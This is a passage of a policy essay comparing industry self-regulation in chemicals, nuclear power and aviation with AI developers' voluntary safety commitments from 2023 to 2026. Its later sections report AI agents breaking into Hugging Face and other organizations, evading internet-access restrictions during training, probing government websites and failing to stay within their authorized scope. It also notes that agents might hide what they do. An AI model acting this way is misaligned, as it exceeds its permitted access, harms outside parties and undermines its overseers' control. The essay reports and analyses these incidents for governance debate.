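If the risk is only 30 per cent, two careless companies do slightly better than two careful ones. A law that punished all carelessness would leave both worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Under a pledge system, the companies would decline to pledge. No official has to estimate the risk, because companies in the model gradually copy whichever strategy has done best. In simulations, pledges combined with effective penalties worked well at low, medium and high risks. When penalties were weak, some companies made pledges and broke them.

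In the model, two companies race and every breach is detected. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more companies, but it is a large assumption that somebody will always detect a breach when developers work in secret. Companies also can't learn to avoid a disaster by imitating others if nobody survives it.

Like the earlier model, this one leaves out harm to anyone but the companies, so when the risk is low, an open refusal to be careful counts as good for society. Pledges of this kind therefore suit dangers that fall mainly on the developers. They are also voluntary only at the start, since a company that backs out is punished.

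### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required its roughly 180 member companies to take part.

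The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox noted that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

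King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires manufacturers to file. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

They found that companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, though the gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In another comparison, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members' by only about 2. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who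 looked only at members might have credited Responsible Care with their improvement, even though non-members improved faster.

The slower improvement doesn't prove that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that few plants changed membership status, so that test relied on little data. They also suspected that companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce. To correct for this, they used pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for instance, might push a company to join without directly making its Louisiana plant cleaner. Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted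 pollution by 15.9 per cent.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year. One plausible explanation is that members took more care over accidents than pollution because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

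The industry answered King and Lenox by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also needed third-party certification. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An outside auditor may add little when the standard doesn't require lower emissions and a bad result has few consequences.

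Responsible Care did seem to help the chemical industry's reputation. An accident at one company also hurt others, but Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover shrank after the programme began. A shared reputation is therefore a weaker incentive than it first appears, because a trade association can improve its members' image without reducing their pollution, whereas overfished waters recover only if people catch fewer fish.

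### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees gives the fullest account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* and considers it a surprising success. The companies were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the nuclear business for all of them.

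According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect a plant and report to its owner. All the plants then receive grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives, so a poorly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of everyone whose business it endangers. In 2011, 26 companies owned 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected them every two years, according to the same journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

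*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) explains why companies put up with this. Ellis, a former head of INPO, cites an ultimatum that made membership compulsory, peer pressure, and insurance rates that depend partly on inspections. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The shared contributions under the Price-Anderson Act also give each owner a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors.

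INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO could therefore threaten a stubborn member with a possible shutdown, which was much worse than a bad grade.

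Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since it began, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. How impressive this is depends on how likely accidents would otherwise have been. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If a serious accident happened once in every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of getting through that period without one would be about

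e^(−4.5) ≈ 1 per cent.

If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 64 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that American reactors are not in the more dangerous category, but not that INPO made them safe, because the commission was inspecting the same plants throughout.

Some critics thought neither body was doing enough. In 1996 the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* complained that known safety problems had gone unrepaired for years. It blamed the industry for resisting repairs and described the commission as captured by the companies it regulated. Rees and these critics could both be partly right. Peer pressure works well against one badly run plant, but when a repair would be expensive for all the members, they all have the same reason to put it off.

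After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for oil companies. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO, because electricity companies mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no secrets to protect from each other. Even the nuclear industry may be losing these advantages. In April 2026, Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join INPO.

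### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, by contrast, the state wrote the safety standards but let manufacturers do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of aircraft, and it has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do part of that work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing itself selected and managed the Boeing employees who did this work. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

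The case for delegating certification work to Boeing was much like the case for self-regulation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA could never have hired enough people to replace them. The transportation department's inspector general later found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The new aircraft had software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA never properly assessed the final version. In two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and 346 people died.

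Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic, according to a House transportation committee report of September 2020. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

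Boeing had the best information about the danger of the software, but it had strong commercial reasons not to share it or invite questions. It was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. But fear of losing the public's trust hadn't made Boeing careful enough, perhaps because nobody making the decisions expected the plane to crash.

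Airline safety had also improved for decades under delegation, so the MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system in its reforms of December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over who represents it and forbade companies to interfere with the representatives' work.

### Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care, including fewer members, a closely shared fate, real inspections and a regulator that could close a plant. Three cases can't show how much each advantage contributed, but each plausibly mattered. Boeing's experience suggests that expertise and a valuable reputation can't replace independent inspection.

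Few companies develop frontier AI. A self-regulatory body with five or six members could detect cheating more easily than one with 180, and each member would have more to lose if the body collapsed. But INPO's members hardly competed with one another, while AI developers are racing one another and won't open their laboratories to rivals.

AI developers only partly share a reputation. Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that people distrust, and surveys suggest that AI is now such an industry. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably lead to severe restrictions on all of them, but after a smaller incident, a bank that stopped using OpenAI's models would probably buy Anthropic's or Google's. Rivals might profit from the failure, whereas no electricity company could gain from another Three Mile Island. Developers also have no common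 insurance fund that would make them pay for each other's accidents.

Inspection is even less developed. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that developers submit models to the federal testing centre voluntarily and can stop at any time, and that the centre's budget is only $15 million. INPO could also hire people who had run reactors well and knew what a good plant looked like. Nobody has yet run a superhuman AI system safely for ten years, so an AI inspector would have less experience to draw on, even with full access.

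*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* is more hopeful, arguing that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups could put AI developers' expertise to use. This seems right for sharing test methods and reports of near misses, since a company can gain from both, but it is less convincing for rules that a company would profit by breaking.

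The threat of government action against AI developers is real but unpredictable. The European Union can fine developers, some states have safety laws, and Congress may pass one. The federal government can also act suddenly, as it did in June 2026 with an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. But a threat makes self-regulation work only if companies can reliably avert it through good conduct. A nuclear operator knew that if it ran its plant well, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would probably let it stay open. A developer that can't predict what will provoke the government has less reason to invest in a standard that may not protect it.

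The regulator's threat is dependable only if a law says what the regulator may do and when. Self-regulation on INPO's model would therefore still coerce companies, including those that had harmed no one. Even an electricity company with a perfect record had to admit INPO's inspectors, and it did so partly because the alternative was worse. INPO is therefore not an example of self-regulation for someone who thinks the state must leave harmless companies alone.

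## What AI developers' voluntary commitments have achieved

AI developers have no inspection body like INPO, but since 2023 they have made a series of public promises about safety. Their record on those promises is the most direct evidence of how far these companies will restrain themselves.

### Four sets of promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined over the following year. According to Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, the first seven companies promised to test their systems internally and with outsiders, and to report publicly on what the systems could do and where they fell short. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights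 can run the model.

No official body was responsible for checking whether companies kept their pledges. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called the pledges vague about accountability, enforcement and timing. The companies said the pledges would last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Common Dreams reported that Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, welcomed the administration's efforts but said voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech".

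At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. But each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it.

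Outsiders could do little about a breach except complain. *Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British politicians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google answered that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

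The companies' published frameworks mostly follow an if-then pattern. If tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, for example, the developer must add specified safeguards before releasing it. Since January 2026 these documents have had some legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. For a company worth $800 billion, that is like a fine of 50 cents for a household worth $400,000. A developer can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

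The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 contains four undertakings, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out nearly in full. Each company should have internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that the problems are fixed.

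Outside auditors may learn more from examining a company's controls than from testing a finished model, since several of this year's incidents happened during training or testing. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories didn't specify who the auditors would be or what they must test. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors' work is also becoming harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that as models grow more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

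The Accord's wording is weaker still. The companies write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A company could implement none of them without breaking this commitment, because it may still believe that it should. The firmer word "will" appears only in a promise to hold regular meetings about standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes the whole document as less detailed than the 2023 pledges. It was written by a former official who negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

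The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. The independent committee overseeing this work should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

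Anyone can use these dates to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not to judge the quality of the audit. The dates also leave the government little time to learn from the results. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton's group, which Trump established on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. If the 120 days began that day, the group's recommendations are due on 1 February, a day after the last deadline and probably before any auditor has finished a serious investigation.

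| Commitment | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Testing, public reports, protection of model weights | No designated body | Bad publicity, and possibly action by the Federal Trade Commission |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published framework, and no model whose risk is intolerable | Each company | Bad publicity |
| Company frameworks | Specified tests and safeguards | Mostly the company | Since January 2026, up to $1 million in California |
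| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | Auditors whom the company hires, and its board | No stated penalty |

### How outsiders have scored the companies

The most systematic study of the 2023 pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

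A company scores zero on this rubric if it disclosed nothing relevant, even if it took precautions privately. The low scores for security might therefore reflect secrecy more than carelessness. But the pledges were supposed to reassure the public, and people outside a company have no reason to be reassured by precautions they can't confirm exist.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling systems more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

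The panel worked from published indicators, so the institute's position on superintelligence doesn't invalidate the grades, but the choice of indicators reflects the institute's priorities. Zuckerberg, who expects customers to punish unsafe products, might reasonably ask why plans for a hypothetical superintelligence should lower Meta's grade for the models it sells now. The same companies do well on the index and on the rubric of Wang and colleagues, but this is only weak evidence that they are the safest, because companies get credit for disclosure on both.

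OpenAI ranked first on the first measure and tied for first on the second, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a serious failure. One breach doesn't discredit either score, though, because a company that runs more tests of more capable models has more opportunities for an accident. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against legally required reports of toxic emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so both assessments mostly measure what companies say and publish rather than how much danger they cause.

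### Promises that competition weakened

The best-known commitment was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

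Anthropic had a reasonable argument against pausing, but its strength depends on whether Anthropic's model would replace a rival's or be released alongside it. Suppose a release by Anthropic carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and a release by a less careful rival carries 3 per cent. If only one of the two models will reach the market, a pause by Anthropic raises the public's risk from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If the rival will release its model either way, the combined risk is about 4 per cent, and a pause lowers it to 3 per cent. The second case seems closer to the truth, because several developers now release frontier models within months of one another. Anthropic could answer that staying in front makes its rivals more careful, which is possible but hard to confirm.

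Thomas goes further and writes that competition left the company no choice. This is too generous, because a company that would lose money by keeping a promise still has a choice. The promise was supposed to matter in exactly this situation, since a pledge to be careful only while it costs little adds almost nothing to what the company would do anyway.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for giving people time to notice new ones, though they could explain the shorter schedule because a machine can run overnight what once took a team weeks. The same month, OpenAI revised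 its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. A developer ought to move a threshold if it learns that the threshold was measuring the wrong thing, and supporters of self-regulation count this flexibility as an advantage. But the company itself decides whether it is moving the threshold for that reason or because the old one was inconvenient.

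In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British AI Security Institute for testing. Mondaq describes this as a first for a major model. Anthropic had no legal duty to submit it, and it is unclear whether the decision broke a promise, because a company can meet a general commitment to outside testing by using another tester. Still, the institute had no power to require a test and lost the chance to find dangers before the public was exposed to them.

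As the race models predict, these changes mostly concern precautions that take time, which is what a company in a race can least spare. Companies have continued to publish frameworks, which takes a few weeks of staff work, more reliably than they have kept promises to wait.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The commitments to test and monitor models did not prevent a series of incidents in which developers' own agents entered outside systems. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). It cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most were probably minor, since an agent visiting a forbidden web page could count as an incident. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications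 to the State Department during tests between May and August.

The companies' response is the best evidence in favour of self-regulation. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

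Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did so even though, six months earlier, it had removed its general promise to pause. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, so the presence or absence of a promise may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

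The shelved release is the most impressive of these decisions, because a finished model is worth a great deal and OpenAI found the problem through its own tests rather than an outsider's complaint. The September pause is harder to interpret because reports differ about its cause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that evaded restrictions on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites over the summer.

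Companies also disclosed much that they might have tried to hide. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the Hugging Face breach and publish its own account. But these disclosures were prompt only when measured from the date the companies discovered the incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach, that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them wouldn't have helped much in cases like these, if nobody at the company had noticed anything wrong.

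The most promising development is Amodei's September proposal to embed outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to them. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a member of the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), compares the evaluators' function to INPO's. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asks who would select the evaluators and suspects that the proposal may be meant to pre-empt government regulation. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss is in a weaker position than an INPO inspector, who has a regulator's backing.

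In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, joined six governments in another voluntary agreement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the agreement.

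### Restraint without law or under threat of it

OpenAI and Anthropic paused without a statute ordering them to. This is important to supporters of self-regulation, such as City Journal, which considers it the best prospect for sensible measures, because the companies saw a danger and stopped faster than any legislature could have made them.

But the developers were already under legal pressure when they acted. When OpenAI paused in August, the European Commission had just gained the power to fine developers, California already had penalties in place, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in response to the Hugging Face breach. By the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's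 AI Strategy* (2026). Clayton called for the government to be "the cop on the beat" and said his group was considering compulsory incident reports.

Older laws also mattered. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, points out in *Slippery slop* that AI companies are already subject to product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and that their executives can be personally liable. An ordinary company that found its software breaking into other people's computers would have good legal reasons to switch it off, whatever its views on AI safety, so a pause in those circumstances is partly compliance with these laws.

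On the other hand, the threat of new federal rules may have been quite weak. The INPO adviser writing in the Los Angeles Times thinks AI's biggest problem might be that the government seems to have lost any credible ability to intervene, no matter who is president. Trump has dismissed the companies' warnings as hoaxes. If the developers thought he would block any serious law, fear of one can't explain much of their restraint. Still, some people in the industry seem to expect intervention. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design ways of slowing down before the government steps in.

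The timing of events doesn't show whether the companies were responding to public pressure or to safety concerns. Anthropic dropped its promise in February, when there was less pressure, and both companies paused after the July breach, when there was much more. This is consistent with their responding to pressure. But the companies also learned from the breach that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, so a company that cared only about safety would also have paused then.

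A rough calculation shows how little the pauses can reveal about motives. Suppose that a company that sincerely cares about the public has a 90 per cent chance of pausing after a breach like July's, and a company that fears only regulators and lawsuits has an 80 per cent chance. If you began by thinking the two equally likely, then after seeing a pause you should think that the chance of sincerity is

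0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

The evidence would be much better if a company gave up a profitable release before outsiders knew of any danger and when no law was expected. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but it happened during a public crisis about the company's agents.

Developers' motives matter less if the threat of law is sure to continue. The nuclear operators who joined INPO also feared their regulator, and that did not leave the public less protected. But if fear of regulation explains the pauses, a legislature can't cite them as a reason to give up its power to regulate, because developers might not show the same restraint without that threat.

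### Whether the FTC can enforce a promise

Some lawyers argued that the FTC could punish companies that broke the voluntary 2023 pledges, which may make the pledges enforceable without new safety rules. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* points out that several companies repeated the pledges on their own websites, and the FTC can act against companies that break promises to consumers. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability* likewise treats the pledges as statements made in the course of trade, which state authorities can also enforce.

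This arrangement is attractive to libertarians. Even Nozick's minimal state protects people against fraud, and a company that advertises an audit it never commissioned is deceiving its customers. Each developer would be bound only by the promises it chose to make, so officials wouldn't have to decide how safe a model should be.

Yet the law against deception doesn't require companies to be safe, only to be honest. In general, the FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It could easily show this if a developer falsely claimed to use an outside auditor, but a developer that dismisses its auditor and announces the fact has misled nobody about its present conduct. Anthropic publicly announced that it was removing its promise to pause, so the FTC would have had difficulty showing that the removal was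 deceptive.

The wording of the Accord makes enforcement even harder, because the FTC can't easily prove that a company doesn't "believe" it "should" have controls. The possibility of enforcement may also encourage developers to make vague promises, or none, because those that make the most precise promises would face the greatest legal risk.

Penalties also tend to come late. For a first offence, the FTC normally obtains an order for the company to stop, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012. A delay that long is tolerable only if people can survive the harm and correct it. Because the law protects consumers, it is also poorly suited to dangers to third parties, such as a nurse who has never read any company's promises and catches an engineered disease.

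In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Wheeler (2026) emphasizes the need to ensure that developers make decisions in the public interest. Enforcing promises can't ensure this by itself, because the companies decide what to promise. If none promises to test for a certain danger, they can all keep their promises while that danger remains.

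Other Brookings writers propose using the companies' work and expertise without letting the companies decide alone which safety measures are enough. After developers offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) criticize American leaders for swinging between industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release, and call for legislation instead.

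Khan is more hostile. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". Her main example is Meta, which began several self-governance initiatives around 2018. She writes that jury trials have since revealed that Meta was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This is a good reason to distrust a company's own account of its safety, but it is weaker evidence against arrangements with outside evaluators, who could in principle have found what Meta concealed.

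### What the record cannot show

Researchers were able to compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that didn't. This is hard to do for AI because nearly every important American developer has signed some voluntary commitment. The Chinese companies that haven't signed make a poor control group because they differ in so many other ways, including their laws, customers and access to computer chips.

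Comparing developers before and after they made their commitments doesn't show what the commitments achieved either. Suppose a company recorded 10 serious incidents in the year before it adopted a framework and 100 in the year after. Its models would also have become more capable and taken on far more work, so without the framework there might have been 300 incidents, or still 100. A year with few incidents might likewise result from careful controls, luck, or agents that hid what they were doing.

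The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If developers had made 40 frontier releases without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk p, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls below 5 per cent only when p is above about 7.2 per cent. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk of several per cent per release, far more than most people would accept.

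The Paris call may eventually allow a better comparison, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and Google and Meta didn't. But companies choose whether to sign. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to correct for the same problem in the chemical industry, and they had thousands of plants to study rather than four developers. If OpenAI reported ten times as many incidents as Meta, it might be running more dangerous systems or looking harder for incidents.

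To tell those apart, researchers would need every developer to count incidents the same way and to report how much its agents were used. A developer that reported alone would look worse than its rivals, so it has little reason to start. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage. Anyone who believes that self-regulation works should welcome the figures, since they could show that it does.

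## Objections to the state as regulator, and designs that answer them

A duty to report incidents helps only if someone in government can understand the reports. Critics of regulation doubt that anyone there can, and they have other objections to the state as regulator. Even if developers take too little care when left alone, officials would not necessarily do better.

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that his colleagues compared real markets with an ideal government, which he called the "nirvana" approach. The fair comparison is with the agency that would really exist. Suppose unregulated AI would do expected harm worth 100. A perfect regulator might prevent 80 of that at a cost of 10, for a total loss of 30. A clumsy regulator that prevented only 20, at a cost of 30, would bring the total loss to 110, leaving the public worse off than with no regulator even though the market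 failure was real.

A common example is the 1962 American law that requires drug makers to prove a new drug works before they can sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the new ones were any better. Drug discovery was slowing in Britain too, so the law probably didn't cause the whole decline. But officials have a reason to be slow. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, but is less likely to be blamed for delaying a good one, because the people who die waiting for it have usually never heard of it.

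This objection counts against licences more than against rules in general, because an official who receives an incident report doesn't delay anything. Other objections to the state as regulator also apply to some duties much more than to others.

### What officials don't know

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson told lawmakers in May 2025 that heavy-handed regulators would always be late because AI would change before they understood it, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*.

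Thresholds based on computing power are the best evidence for this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many of them would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. Those models owed much of their ability to further training of an existing model, and legislators had written the thresholds before anyone was doing this on a large scale.

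Ball puts improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms at about 400 per cent a year, which means that the same computing achieves five times as much. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations with only

10²⁶ ÷ 5³ = 8 × 10²³.

The new model would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so more small companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold starts to cover models that no longer worry anyone. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, and cover all of a frontier developer's models, its research practices, and its security. That works as long as the danger stays with large companies.

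Rules that depend on a definition have a similar weakness. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. Developers already use coding agents to improve their training software, and some let agents run experiments and pick the best results. An official would have to decide which of these practices count as recursive self-improvement, and by then developers might have changed their methods.

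But a law can make developers share what they know. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. A duty to report tests and their results goes out of date slowly because it doesn't name any particular test. It also gives legislators the evidence they would need to decide whether to write a stricter rule.

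Developers don't always know more than outsiders. Hugging Face had already announced a breach when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An inspector who knew much less about AI but was assigned to watch for unusual network traffic might have noticed the attack sooner.

### Whom the regulator serves

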